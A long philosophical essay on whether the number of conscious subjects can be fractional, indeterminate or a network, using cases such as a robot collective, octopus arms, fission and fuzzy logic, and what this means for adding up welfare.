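Without choosing a cutoff, we can still say that there are ten tightly connected platoons, that the platoons are loosely connected to one another, and that Aleph is on the edge. This description is accurate and quite detailed, though it doesn't include a number of subjects.

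Schwitzgebel and Nelson make a similar point by suggesting that a massive AI system might need to be described the way we can describe a cloudy sky. Sometimes the clouds are easy to count. When they aren't, a geometrical description can still show exactly how they cluster, which is more informative than saying there are more than three. Weather observers already do something like this when they record how many eighths of the sky are covered rather than the number of clouds. The comparison is optimistic in one respect, because we can measure how much water is in each part of a cloud but have no instrument for measuring how unified two experiences are.

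*Mind is uncountable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar proposal, based on a version of the argument from gradual change in which a surgeon cuts an awake patient's brain in half one nerve fibre at a time. The post assumes that tiny physical changes produce only tiny mental ones, and suggests that parts of experience may be bound together more or less strongly. For example, the green of a leaf is tightly bound to the leaf's shape, the tree is less tightly bound to the sky, and sights are less tightly bound to sounds. A theory of consciousness should therefore produce a graph (a network of points and lines) rather than a set of separate experiences. We could still group the graph's points into clusters for practical purposes, if we remembered that this was a simplification.

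Commenters disputed the assumption about tiny changes. A neuron fires only when its input reaches a threshold, so a very small difference can have large effects. The poster conceded that a brain might have time to make such a sudden change, since a moment of experience takes some physical time, but said that brain imaging should then be able to detect it. The objection weakens the argument that in-between states must exist, but not the case for using a graph, which can record a sudden change just as well as a gradual one.

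The post also proposes measuring the total amount of experience with "a suitable graph metric", but doesn't specify which. The simplest candidate is the total strength of the links. That total is 100 in the mixed, uniform and graded systems, so this metric loses the same information as the count of 101.

Networks are especially useful where a count exaggerates a small change. In another of Schwitzgebel and Nelson's examples, 200 robots share a hovering box that produces 999,999 experiences for all of them, and each robot also has one faint experience of its own. A prankster then switches off the private experiences. If we count fields of experience, and robots that share exactly the same experiences form one mind, the number of minds falls from 200 to one. A network of experiences loses 200 points, and the other 999,999 remain unchanged.

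A network of pairs can't show whether three robots all share one workspace or each pair has a separate workspace that the third robot can't reach, because every pair is linked in both arrangements. The LessWrong post mentions a hypergraph as a possible alternative to a graph. A hypergraph can link three or more points at once, so it would show the difference. But it could be very large, since 201 parts can form about 3 × 10<sup>60</sup> groups of two or more.

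Some of those groups would themselves be candidate minds. *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* raises the question of whether, if all of China formed a collective mind, China minus one person would form another. Leaving out one robot at a time would give 200 more candidates within Aleph's system. A hypergraph could show that these candidates overlap almost completely, but someone would still have to decide whether each counts as a mind.

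### Is this still an answer to "how many?"

When every link in a network is definite and the links are transitive, we can still count a whole number of subjects. In unclear cases we can do so only if we add a rule, such as a cutoff, and the choice of rule may determine whether we count one, eleven or 201. In those cases, the network seems to replace the question "how many subjects are there?" with questions about which parts are joined, and how closely.

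The replacement is better for some purposes. Schwitzgebel and Nelson ask who has made a promise when it comes from A3's mouth. They also ask whether A3, if it throws itself into a volcano after instructions from Aleph, is a person committing suicide at another's command or more like a limb that a single person sacrifices. A3's links to Aleph and the other robots bear directly on both questions, and the total number of subjects hardly matters. But Schwitzgebel and Nelson also ask how many people die if the whole system is destroyed, and someone who wants a total may reasonably feel that a diagram doesn't answer that question.

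Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog post *New Paper in Draft* (2023) suggested other ways to count the minds. One suggested that the robots are parts of a single individual as long as they identify as parts of it, and that a robot becomes separate if it chooses to leave. Another suggested asking whether each robot serves its own interests or those of the whole, but noted that soldiers sometimes die for their countries without being parts of one mind. The same reader thought there is no fact of the matter about how many minds there are until we choose a definition of "mind". These proposals may be sensible ways to count persons or agents, but they don't settle how many bundles of experience there are, since two subjects could share every goal and still feel different pains.

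Researchers who study real AI systems also have to choose what to count as a mind. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes that a language model takes part in many conversations and runs on chips in widely separated data centres, and asks which of the processes involved belong to the same mind. It looks for entities whose behaviour we can predict by attributing a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires to them, and it considers this search worthwhile even if none of them is conscious. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability, also counts agents by coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. By that standard, Aleph and its robots might be exactly one agent if their beliefs and desires fitted together well enough, even if it remained unclear how many conscious subjects there were among them.

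*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes two quantities a forecaster might estimate: the number of distinct individuals and the total cognitive work the systems do. Measuring work doesn't require deciding where one individual ends and another begins. Aleph and its robots could perform the same number of operations per second whether they made up one subject or 201, so the measurement would be well defined in every version of the case, but it couldn't be used to determine how many subjects there were.

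## The octopus, and adding up welfare when the count is not a known whole number

Aleph and its robots are fictional, but an octopus has a somewhat similar layout, with a central brain and eight arms that do much of their own processing. About 350 million of its 500 million neurons are in the arms, roughly 44 million in each. According to the research that Gottlieb and Fischer review, the brain seems to have no point-for-point map of the body. An octopus has no rigid skeleton, so it has no fixed joints on which to base such a map. The brain sends an arm a general command, and the arm's own nerves control the details. When an octopus fetches something, for instance, the arm has to bend at exactly the right point, like an elbow, and the program for this movement is in those nerves.

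A severed arm keeps many of these abilities. In experiments published in 1963, Rowell pricked severed arms with a pin, and they flinched and moved away. The philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante has argued that each arm is a cognitive system in its own right. In 2020, Birch, Schnell and Clayton asked whether an octopus could have two conscious perspectives, one for the brain and one for all the arms together, or even nine, one for the brain and one for each arm. The arms might share a perspective because a band of nerve tissue connects them.

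### What would justify counting nine?

Gottlieb and Fischer use "multitudes view" for the idea that normal adults of some nonhuman species ordinarily contain more than one conscious subject. They ask what evidence could support this view, without arguing that it is false, and distinguish two ways of looking for that evidence.

The "duplication strategy" comes from Schechter's work on split-brain patients. It begins with people who have lost a whole hemisphere, or the use of one, and are still conscious. In anyone with two hemispheres, the part consisting of everything except the left hemisphere closely resembles such a person, and so does the part consisting of everything except the right. Since people with one hemisphere are conscious, each of these parts must also have what consciousness requires. This establishes two sources of experience without relying on a theory of what consciousness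 is.

It doesn't yet establish two subjects, because two working hemispheres may interact so closely that they support only one. The next step is to find out whether the patient can use the two hemispheres' experiences together in speech, reasoning and action. If she can't, and if experiences are unified only when someone can use them together in this way, there are two subjects. The second condition is contentious. Bayne and Chalmers, for example, have interpreted split-brain patients as having unified experiences that they can't use together.

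This strategy can't get started with an octopus. An arm doesn't closely resemble anything that we already know to be conscious.

The "mind-first strategy" takes the steps in the opposite order. An investigator decides what makes a process mental and what makes two mental processes parts of the same mind, then counts the minds, and finally asks which of them are conscious. The investigator can apply this strategy to an octopus, but needs a theory of minds and a way to tell conscious states from unconscious ones.

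Carls-Diamante counts minds by looking for systems that can function independently, and severed arms are her most striking evidence. Gottlieb and Fischer object that what an arm can do when severed doesn't show whether it is a separate mind while attached. By the same reasoning, everyone with an intact corpus callosum would have two minds, because surgery could separate the hemispheres. Amputation might also create new minds, much as an amoeba becomes two when it divides.

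Schechter's distinction between direct and indirect interaction applies to an intact octopus, and the evidence there favours one mind. Gutnick and colleagues showed in 2011 that an octopus can use what it sees to guide a single arm through a maze. Only the central brain has the visual information, so the brain and the arm seem to interact directly.

Even if each arm is a mind, it may not be a conscious one. Unconscious processing can be sophisticated. Marshall and Halligan described a patient, P.S., whose brain damage left her unaware of things on one side. When she was shown two houses, one with flames on the side she didn't notice, she consistently said she would rather live in the other. So an arm's ability to sense and respond doesn't show that it has experiences.

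The main theories of consciousness don't supply the missing evidence about whether each arm is conscious. On global workspace theory, each arm would need its own workspace. Octopuses may have a workspace, since they can combine what they see and touch as they learn, but this is evidence about the whole animal. On higher-order theories, each arm would need some awareness of its own states. Integrated information theory counts even some simple systems as conscious, but the arms of an intact octopus may lie outside the region where Φ is highest, in which case the theory implies they aren't conscious. Behavioural tests don't supply the evidence either. Octopuses can learn a relation between two stimuli and then quickly learn the reverse, which some researchers treat as a sign of consciousness, but nobody has shown that an arm can do this by itself.

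The severed arm's reaction to a pin is also weak evidence of pain, because people with complete spinal injuries can pull their legs away from something harmful without feeling anything. In 2021, Crook injected acetic acid into the arms of pygmy octopuses, which groomed the injured spot until she numbed it. They also came to prefer the chamber where they had received the anaesthetic. This is good evidence that octopuses feel pain, but Crook concluded that the central brain processes the harmful signal rather than the arm, so the arm itself may feel nothing.

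### What the credence of 0.025 is about

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, wanted to know whether the possibility of several *welfare subjects* in one animal should affect how people divide resources among species. In a summary of his report for its Moral Weight Project, Gottlieb gives a credence of 0.025, or one chance in forty, to the hypothesis that octopuses ordinarily contain up to nine welfare subjects.

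A welfare subject, in his sense, must have experiences that feel good or bad. An arm that felt only neutral touch would be a conscious subject but not a welfare subject. The figure is therefore not his credence that an octopus has nine conscious subjects, and it doesn't mean that each arm is 0.025 of a subject. He gives a slightly higher credence, 0.035, to there being up to nine welfare subjects in rare circumstances, such as when all the arms have been cut off. For split-brain patients, he would put the credence in multiple subjects as high as 0.1.

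These low numbers partly reflect where he starts. He assumes that each animal has one subject unless there is strong evidence to the contrary, and that most kinds of conscious state have unconscious counterparts. He finds some evidence that the arms are minds but none that they are conscious or can feel good or bad. Someone who did not start by presuming one subject could accept all of his evidence and still give a higher credence to nine subjects.

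### An expected count of 1.8

Suppose, to make the arithmetic easier, that someone has a credence of 0.9 that an octopus contains one subject and 0.1 that it contains nine. The expected count is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8

This person thinks the number of subjects is either one or nine, so they are certain that it isn't 1.8. (If Gottlieb assigned all of his 0.025 to exactly nine subjects and the remaining 0.975 to one, his expected count would be 1.2.) Unlike Bostrom's 0.85 of a mind, an expected count depends on what we know. If a decisive experiment showed that octopus arms feel nothing, the expected count would fall from 1.8 to 1, even though no octopus had changed.

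An expected count also doesn't show how much is at stake if we are wrong about the number of subjects. A credence of 0.2 in one subject and 0.8 in two gives 1.8 as well, but someone with those credences expects to be wrong by at most one subject.

The difference grows when we consider many animals. If each of 1,000 octopuses had an independent one-in-ten chance of containing nine subjects, the total would probably be close to 1,800. But octopuses have similar nervous systems, so if one contains nine subjects, presumably they all do. The total is then either 1,000 or 9,000, neither of which is close to 1,800.

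### From a count to a welfare total

Suppose that every subject in a system feels 10 units of pain. This is a simplification, since no such unit exists and subjects might suffer to different degrees, but it lets us compare how each way of recording the number of subjects affects the total pain.

| Record of the count | Total pain |
|---|---|
| The amount 0.85 | 8.5 |
| The open interval (0,1) | Strictly between 0 and 10 |
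| The set {1,9} | 10 or 90, and nothing between |
| A vector | None until someone chooses weights |
| An expected count of 1.8 | 10 or 90, with an expected total of 18 |

The first total, 10 × 0.85, makes sense only if fractions of a subject can be multiplied and added this way. If 0.85 instead measures how close the system is to being one whole subject, the record should be {0,1} and the total is 0 or 10.

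An interval can be enough to settle a choice. If a vet has one dose of painkiller and could give it to another animal with a pain of 12 units, that animal should get it, since 12 is more than any total below 10. If the other animal's pain is 4 units, the vet can't decide from the interval alone.

A vector could describe each octopus arm as separate from the brain to degree 0.8 in sensing, 0.6 in movement and 0.1 in learning (these figures are invented). If we weight the three equally, each arm is separate to degree 0.5. Treating that as half a subject gives 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5 subjects, or a total of 50 units of welfare at 10 units per subject. The total is 74 if only sensing matters and 18 if only learning matters. These totals differ only because of the weights, so the choice of weights would need support from a theory of consciousness.

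A total of 18 can also arise in a third way. Gottlieb notes that subjects within one animal may differ in how much they can suffer. If the brain's subject has a pain of 10 units and each of eight arm subjects has a pain of 1 unit, the total is 18, with nine definite subjects and no uncertainty. Someone who reads only the total can't tell whether it represents nine unequal sufferers, a weighted vector or an average over two possibilities.

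Multiplying by nine also assumes that a harm affects every subject. An injury to one arm might hurt only that arm's subject, or both that subject and the brain's. Gottlieb lists this as a separate question, though he thinks the evidence is too limited for us to need an answer.

### Deciding when there is nothing left to find out

Gottlieb and Fischer assume that there is always an objective answer to how many subjects an animal contains. If so, the set {1,9} only lists the numbers of subjects in an octopus that we can't yet rule out. But the independence of an octopus arm comes in degrees, so it could be indeterminate whether the arms are separate subjects or parts of one. No experiment would then replace {1,9} with a single number, and it isn't obvious that we should assign probabilities to the two possibilities.

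A similar problem arises for survival. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, uses Peter van Inwagen's story of a machine called the Cabinet. Alpha goes in and a person called Omega comes out, changed in such a way that it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself. Before he goes in, a broker offers him an investment that would cost him a final party but make Omega rich. Williams assigns these values to the outcomes:

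| | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If the Cabinet instead gave Alpha a 50 per cent *chance* of surviving, he could average each row. Investing would be worth 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest. In the indeterminate case, Alpha knows all the relevant facts and has no probability to weight the outcomes by.

Williams develops a theory on which Alpha shouldn't compromise between the columns. A sharpening is an acceptable way of making "Alpha survives" precise. Each sharpening recommends one of the two actions, and an action is permissible if at least one sharpening recommends it. Alpha should pick at random, with each action's probability set by the share of sharpenings that recommend it.

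Williams's theory can be extended to the octopus. Suppose the vet's one dose could relieve either the octopus or another animal whose pain is definitely 40 units. If the octopus is one subject, its pain is 10 units and the other animal should get the dose. If it is nine, its pain is 90 units and the octopus should get it. Averaging 10 and 90 gives 50, so a vet who averaged would treat the octopus, whereas the theory permits either choice.

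Williams distinguishes picking at random from deciding to toss a coin, and the same example shows why. If the octopus is one subject, tossing a coin would relieve an average of 25 units, less than the 40 from treating the other animal. If the octopus is nine subjects, tossing a coin would relieve an average of 65, less than the 90 from treating the octopus. The coin toss isn't the best option in either case, so it isn't permissible.

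However, a series of random choices can go wrong. Suppose a laboratory can treat the octopus by giving up 20 units of relief for other animals, which is worthwhile if the octopus is nine subjects. It can later cancel the treatment and recover 15 of those units, which is worthwhile if the octopus is only one subject. If it does both, the octopus gets nothing and the other animals lose 5 units, which is worse than doing nothing whether the octopus is one subject or nine.

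Williams discusses a similar trap for Alpha, in which the broker offers to buy back the investment. His solution is to keep a record of which sharpenings are still allowed, and to rule out those on which an action already taken was wrong. The laboratory paid for the octopus's treatment on the assumption that the octopus is nine subjects, so under this rule it must keep that assumption and refuse to cancel.

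*Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* objects to Williams's theory and argues that no rule of rationality is essentially about how a person's states or actions at different times fit together. On that view, the laboratory's choice last week can't by itself make today's choice irrational. Something else must then explain what is wrong with losing 5 units for nothing.

The opposite approach is to let indeterminate possibilities count in proportion. Williams (2014), in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, develops this approach by assuming that Alpha's selfish concern is for his own survival and that he should care about Omega in proportion to the strength of their psychological connections. Suppose Omega's life after the Cabinet is worth 200 units with the riches and 100 without, and the connections have a strength of 0.7. Investing is then worth −100 + 0.7 ×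 200, or 40, and refusing is worth −90 + 0.7 × 100, or −20, so Alpha should invest.

Williams shows that, under these assumptions, a person's confidence in an indeterminate claim should equal the claim's degree of determinacy. If "the octopus is one subject" is determinate to degree 0.9 and "the octopus is nine subjects" to degree 0.1, the total to use is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90, which is again 18. Indeterminacy would then affect decisions just as ignorance does, except that no discovery about the octopus could remove it.

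It is hard to choose between these approaches for the octopus. The argument for proportional concern relies on the idea that psychological connections matter in survival, and there is no equally familiar reason to weight the number of sufferers by a degree of determinacy. Random choice avoids inventing a compromise, but on one acceptable count it lets the vet relieve 40 units of pain and leave 90 untreated. Williams warns against assuming that every kind of indeterminacy calls for the same response. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, he surveys three kinds of approach to moral decisions under indeterminacy and says we can't yet tell which is right.

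### One pain, two sufferers

So far, each subject has had its own pain. According to Gottlieb, Peter Godfrey-Smith considers a model in which an octopus sometimes contains two subjects who share a single pain, although he doubts that octopuses really contain more than one subject. A shared pain of 10 units adds 10 to the total if we count it once, and 20 if we count it once for each subject.

Philosophers first met this problem in cases where one person will later become two. On one account, two people share the body until the split. *Should the Number of Overlapping Experiencers Count?* (2021) describes a case in which Manuel and Jimena have equally painful migraines and only Manuel will later split. If we have only one painkiller, we seem to have no more reason to give it to Manuel than to Jimena. But if two people already share Manuel's body, giving it to him relieves two people instead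 of one.

Briggs and Nolan (2015), in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, make the result more extreme. Six people are about to share a cherry pie. The first sixth of a pie gives a person 32 units of pleasure, and each further sixth gives half as much as the one before, so equal shares seem best. Then one of them announces that doctors will divide him into a hundred people next week, which means that a hundred overlapping people are already present. He will have digested the pie by then, so the split won't affect the pleasure. If he eats the whole pie, the other five people lose 160 units in total, but each of the hundred gains 31, for a total of 3,100. Anyone who wants the greatest total happiness for people must apparently let him have it all.

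Briggs and Nolan present this as a problem, not as a reason to count the pleasure a hundred times. The problem arises only if people can overlap completely for a time and we add up happiness person by person. They also discuss David Lewis's Methuselah, who lives for 969 years while his memories and character change completely every 137 years. If a person is any stretch of life that is closely connected throughout and couldn't be longer without losing that connection, each 137-year stretch is a different person. If time is infinitely divisible, infinitely many people are then present at his 300th birthday. A free cake that pleases them all would add infinite happiness, but the total was already infinite, so a simple sum can't show that the cake makes things better.

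Counting pains rather than sufferers avoids these results. It also works better for the aliens in Massive Overlap, whose two bundles of experience differ only in that one includes a green dot and the other a red dot. If the bundles share a pain of 10 units, counting sufferers gives a total of 20, which seems too high. In the version with twenty disunified pairs, counting sufferers would count that one pain as more than ten million units.

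Counting pains rather than subjects seems less fair when two subjects share little else. Suppose two people with otherwise separate lives share a single toothache. It ruins a concert for one and keeps the other from sleeping. Each can reasonably complain that a total of 10, which counts the toothache once, leaves one of them out.

A good way to reconcile these reactions is to consider the toothache's other effects. Suppose the bare sensation is bad by 4 units and the distress it causes in a person's wider experience adds another 6. The two people share the sensation but not the distress, so the total is 4 + 6 + 6 = 16. In Massive Overlap, the aliens also share the distress, so the total is 4 + 6 = 10. Both totals count each bad experience once. This explains why sharing a pain can be nearly as bad as having two, but it doesn't fully satisfy someone who thinks the sensation itself harms each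 person separately.

Roelofs's rule of counting nearly identical subjects as one also gives 10 in Massive Overlap. But when two subjects share half their experiences, the count is {1,2}, so the total is 10 or 20. Adding up experiences instead of subjects can still give one definite total in that case, provided we can say which experiences there are and how bad each one is.

### Minds inside minds

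One subject can also contain others. Suppose that each octopus arm is a subject and that the whole animal is a further subject that includes them. In *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, Brian Tomasik argues that cases like this cause problems for adding up welfare across individuals, because minds can have unclear borders and one mind can contain another.

Tomasik rejects removing the nesting by counting only the smallest minds or only the largest. A collective mind may have experiences that none of its members has, so we can't ignore it, and its members don't stop being conscious because they belong to it. If each subject has 10 units of pain, counting only the eight arms gives 80 and counting only the whole octopus gives 10. Counting all nine minds gives 90, as long as their pains are separate.

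This is hard to manage because the borders are unclear. An octopus plus a cubic centimetre of water might count as another mind. Tomasik considers counting every possible system, much as Roelofs does, but the number would be astronomical. Counting only connected systems still leaves far too many, and most of them are nearly identical.

A more promising idea is to define a template for each kind of experience, such as a certain type of fear, and count the smallest systems that fit it. This excludes the water next to the octopus, because the octopus fits the template without it. We could also weight each system by how well it fits, which would again allow fractional counts. But a complete list of templates might be almost as long as the list of systems, and a short one might leave out many experiences that matter.

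Tomasik would prefer to evaluate the world without dividing it into individuals. Something like kinetic energy is easy to total that way, but it is hard to see why it would matter morally, and welfare seems to belong to particular systems with feelings and preferences. For now he uses a method he admits is crude. He identifies the most obvious levels of organisation and the most obvious individuals at each level, weights those individuals by how sentient they seem, and adds them up. For the octopus, this would probably mean counting one animal and perhaps eight arms with small weights, but the method does not determine what the weights should be.

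Forecasters of digital populations also have to choose a unit, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* offers both individuals and cognitive work. A welfare total based on individuals would depend on all the choices above. A total based on work would avoid those choices but would require a separate reason to think that suffering increases with work, because a system could do immense numbers of calculations and feel nothing.

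## Whether decimals claim false precision

Many of the figures in these cases, such as Bostrom's 0.85 of a mind or a weight for an octopus arm, look more exact than anyone could justify. Schwitzgebel and Nelson raise this worry about the growing workspace, saying that real numbers might suggest implausible precision "unless construed as mere approximations". This worry adds to their doubt about what could make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction.

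Critics who say a decimal claims false precision might mean that nobody can know the exact value, or that there is no exact value to know. Critics often make both objections together, but the two need different answers.

### An unknown value, and no value at all

A jar holds an exact number of coins. Someone who glances at it and says "413" has overstated what they know, and can correct this by saying "about 400". If subjects come in definite fractions, a system could be exactly 0.3589 of a subject even if nobody ever found out. A decimal could then overstate what someone knows, as the guess of 413 does.

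A person's height, by contrast, has no exact value in nanometres, because people stretch and shrink as they breathe and no fact determines which flakes of skin still belong to them. Even so, 1.78 metres can be a good approximation of someone's height, since every sensible way of making "height" more exact gives a result within a centimetre or so of that figure. An approximation therefore requires the acceptable values to lie close together, but it doesn't require a single exact value.

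This limits the use of Schwitzgebel and Nelson's exception. For a workspace of size 1,250, the linear, logarithmic and S-shaped curves gave values from 0.07 to 0.32, so they don't agree on any value that could be rounded to "about 0.25". Bostrom's decimals are easier to defend near the top of the scale. If a computer's gates make one error in a billion operations, the three formulas that gave values from 0.85 to 0.98 for the 99 per cent gate all give an error-free run a value within 0.00000002 of a whole mind, so "about one" is safe.

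Writing fewer digits helps only a little. By the usual convention, "0.8" covers everything from 0.75 to 0.85, so someone who writes it isn't choosing between 0.80 and 0.81. They are still claiming that the value is about 0.8 rather than 0.3, and the doubt about what could make such a claim true applies here too.

### When halves and sums mean something

Measurement theory studies which calculations with numbers correspond to facts about the things measured. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters. Geologists rank minerals by which can scratch which, with talc at 1, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. They could renumber diamond as 50 without losing any information, so it is meaningless to say that diamond is ten times as hard as talc on this scale.

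Length is measured on a ratio scale, where the only free choice is the unit. A plank that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet. Adding lengths also makes sense, because it corresponds to laying planks end to end.

A useful test is to replace the numbers with others that record the same facts equally well, and see which statements stay true. For the workspace, the facts are that a larger workspace is nearer to a whole subject, that size 1,000 amounts to zero subjects, and that size 2,000 amounts to one. Squaring every value on the linear curve preserves these facts.

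| Statement | Linear values | Squared values |
|---|---|---|
| Size 1,500 is nearer to one subject than size 1,250 | True (0.5 and 0.25) | True (0.25 and 0.0625) |
| Size 1,500 amounts to twice as much as size 1,250 | True | False: four times as much |
| Two systems of size 1,500 add up to one subject | True (0.5 + 0.5) | False (0.25 + 0.25) |

Only the statement about order passes, so the workspace supports an ordinal scale with two fixed points. Fixing both ends of a scale doesn't fix the values in between. If we mark a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer at the same two temperatures and divide each tube evenly, they disagree between those marks, because the two liquids expand differently as they warm. Scientists needed a theory of heat to choose between them. We don't yet have a comparable theory for the workspace, so "0.5" means only "halfway between the fixed points on this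 particular scale". A better theory of consciousness might give the number more meaning, but we can't assume that one will.

Bostrom's example of an unreliable computer supplies a unit and a way of adding, because one perfect run makes one mind and two separate perfect runs make two. Half a mind is then an amount that equals one whole copy when doubled. This amount would also make a difference to evidence, which is one of the ways Bostrom gives meaning to the number of experiences. Suppose you are running either on one of a million perfect machines or on one of two million machines whose lucky runs contain half a mind each. If experiences count as evidence in proportion to their quantity, you should think the two possibilities equally likely.

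In Bostrom's case, a decimal means something, but we still can't work out which decimal is right. We can check that two planks are together as long as a third by laying them end to end beside it, but we can't compare two half-minds with a whole one this way, and the experience feels the same in each. The case supports a ratio scale in principle, but we can identify only the whole-number values on it.

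The overlap-adjusted count for the aliens is in nearly the same position. It would be the same in any unit of experience, because the unit cancels out, but it requires a ratio scale for amounts of experience. Without one, the count can only be used for ranking.

It may not even be possible to rank split-brain patients by how divided their minds are. L.B. could name things on the left but not combine the two sides, while N.G. could combine the two sides but not name things on the left. Their minds don't seem to be equally divided either. If they were, any improvement in N.G.'s ability to combine the two sides would make her mind less divided than his, but it isn't clear that a slight improvement would.

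Aleph and its robots raise the same problem many times over. Traffic between a robot and the orbiter is measured in bits per second, which is a ratio scale, but twice the traffic needn't mean twice the unity. We can say that one system is more unified than another if every link in it is at least as strong and some are stronger. If some links are stronger and others weaker, there is no fact about which system is more unified.

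The octopus's expected count of 1.8 is a different kind of decimal. Probabilities can be added and averaged, so the arithmetic is sound, but the result is only as exact as the credence used to calculate it. If the credence in nine subjects could reasonably be anything from 0.05 to 0.15, the expected count could be anything from 1.4 to 2.2. In a 2019 paper, Nicholas Smith explores the parallel between this complaint about exact credences and the complaint about exact degrees of truth.

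### Two and a half oranges

People count in fractions. If there are three oranges on a table and someone eats half of one, we say that two and a half oranges are left. The philosopher Nathan Salmon found a puzzle in this remark. If the remaining half is an orange, there are three oranges on the table, and if it isn't, there are two. Either way, the number of oranges isn't between two and three. The puzzle remains even if half an orange counts as an orange, because we can eat half of that half, and a quarter of an orange surely isn't one.

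Haida and Trinh give the example of John, who has read *The Brothers Karamazov*, *Crime and Punishment* and half of *Demons*. It is true that John has read 2.5 novels, but this would be a contradiction if it meant that the set of novels he has read has 2.5 members, because sets never have fractional numbers of members.

According to Snyder, a traditional view that goes back at least to Frege sharply separates counting from measuring. When we count apples, we pair separate apples with the numbers one, two, three and so on, and use no numbers in between. In *Counting as a Type of Measuring*, David Liebesman treats counting as a kind of measuring, partly because it is false that there are exactly two bagels when there are two and a half. *Counting by Identity* (2016) defends the view he rejects, that we count things by asking which of them are identical, and argues that sentences about measurements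 don't report counts.

The dispute has limited bearing on conscious subjects. Even if "two and a half oranges" reports a measurement, the report is true, so the grammar of counting doesn't rule out fractional subjects. Liebesman also distinguishes parts from partial objects. The left half of an uncut orange is a part of an orange, but nobody adds it to the number of oranges on the table. Likewise, Marcel's taste of cake is a part of his experience, but we don't count it as a fraction of a further subject.

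When an orange is cut in half, its weight, volume and juice all fall by nearly the same fraction, so "half" works well even if the knife misses the middle. Most candidates for fractional subjects lack such an obvious quantity. Bostrom's amounts of experience are meant to be like juice, because the quality of what remains is unchanged. The growing workspace is more like a half-built house. A builder may call the house half finished by cost or by working days, and the two figures may differ. On either measure, two half-built houses don't add up to one that can shelter a family.

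### Ten systems at one-tenth each

Mathematicians find the size of a fuzzy set by adding up its members' degrees of membership, which makes fractional counting look easy. If ten systems each belong to the set of conscious subjects to degree 0.1, the set has a size of one.

As with the four machines of size 1,250, this is a count of subjects only if the decimal measures an amount and not closeness to a border. Decimals that measure closeness can't be added up to make whole subjects, just as ten men who have barely begun to lose their hair don't add up to one bald man.

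Even within fuzzy logic, the same degrees of truth can give conflicting answers. *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* (Marra, 2013) describes a well-known system, dating back to Jan Łukasiewicz's work in the 1920s, that has two ways of saying "or". With the ordinary "or", "A or B" is as true as the truer of the two statements. Strong disjunction instead adds their degrees of truth, up to a maximum of 1. If "this system is a subject" is true to degree 0.1 for each of the ten systems, the claim that at least one of them is a subject is true to degree 0.1 with the ordinary "or" but completely true with strong disjunction.

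The ordinary "or" gives the better answer for ten identical machines, since adding more unclear cases doesn't make any of them clearer. The strong "or" treats the degrees as if they were portions of something. To choose between the two, we need to know already whether a tenth of a subject is a portion.

### The dispute over degrees of truth

Philosophers of vagueness have argued about decimals like these for decades. Susan Haack complained in 1979 that fuzzy logic forces us to say that a man is tall to degree 0.6 and not 0.5. Michael Tye wrote that such theories replace vagueness with "the most incredible and refined precision". Rosanna Keefe put the objection most sharply when she asked what could settle that her coat is red to degree 0.322 and not 0.321. Marra, who collects these passages, accepts that any theory with numerical degrees needs an answer to this objection.

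He also argues that the objection mixes a problem in logic with a problem about meaning. The rules of Łukasiewicz's logic describe how the degree of a complex statement depends on the degrees of its parts. They don't assign a degree to "Vincenzo Marra is tall", so the puzzle about a particular value arises only when someone adds the information that he is tall to degree *r*. Similarly, Bostrom can be right that amounts of experience add up even if nobody can justify assigning a given machine an exact amount, such as 0.85.

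In *Vagueness by numbers* (1998), Keefe compares degrees of truth with physical measurement and argues that they fall short in several ways. One problem concerns what she calls connectedness, roughly the principle that for any two things, either one is redder, or taller, than the other or they are equally so. Many vague words violate this principle. If one clever person is good at chess and another at languages, it may be that neither is cleverer and that they aren't equally clever either. This objection applies fully to split-brain patients and to Aleph, but not to the workspace, where every system can be ranked by size alone.

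Keefe also argues that the rules for words like "not" require one uniquely correct set of numbers, which she finds implausible. In Łukasiewicz's logic, for example, the degree of "not P" is one minus the degree of P. Suppose "system A is a subject" has degree 0.6 and "system B is a subject" has degree 0.5. Then "A is a subject" is truer than "B is not a subject", which has degree 0.5. If we square the original degrees, A still ranks above B, but "A is a subject" now has degree 0.36 and "B is not a subject" has degree 0.75, so the second statement is truer. Someone who uses this rule for "not" therefore can't treat the numbers as a mere ranking.

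A person who records amounts of experience doesn't need that rule. But adding the amounts has much the same effect, since squaring them also changes the totals, so anyone who wants to add them has to defend more than their order.

Keefe's remaining complaint is that the numbers are redundant. Once we have given a man's height, she argues, a further number for his degree of tallness serves no distinct purpose. Similarly, someone who knows that the workspace's size is 1,250 may wonder what the 0.25 adds. The decimal is still useful because it shows where differences in size start and stop mattering to the count. People who are 2.05 and 2.15 metres tall differ in height, but both are simply tall. Likewise, workspaces of size 2,000 and 5,000 each count as one subject. A list of the sizes at which the case is clear could serve the same purpose, though.

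In *Measurement of Vague Predicates*, Katz (2013) proposes that a borderline statement's degree of truth is the share of permissible ways to make its vague terms precise that make it true.

But the share depends on how we spread the possible lines. If we measure the workspace by the number of processes it reaches and spread the lines evenly between 1,000 and 2,000, a system of size 1,250 has a degree of 0.25. We could instead measure it by the number of possible links between those processes, which grows roughly with the square of the number of processes. If we spread the lines evenly between 1,000,000 and 4,000,000, the share below the same system is (1,562,500 − 1,000,000) / 3,000,000, or about 0.19. The permissible lines are the same in both cases, so Katz's proposal explains what a degree is but doesn't determine its value.

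In 2002, Roy Cook replied to the worry about precision by treating the numbers as parts of a model. Some features of a model represent the thing being modeled, and others are there only because of how the model was built. A model ship may show the shape of the hull accurately, but the glue holding it together doesn't represent anything about the real ship. On this approach, the order of the degrees might represent something real even though the third decimal place does not.

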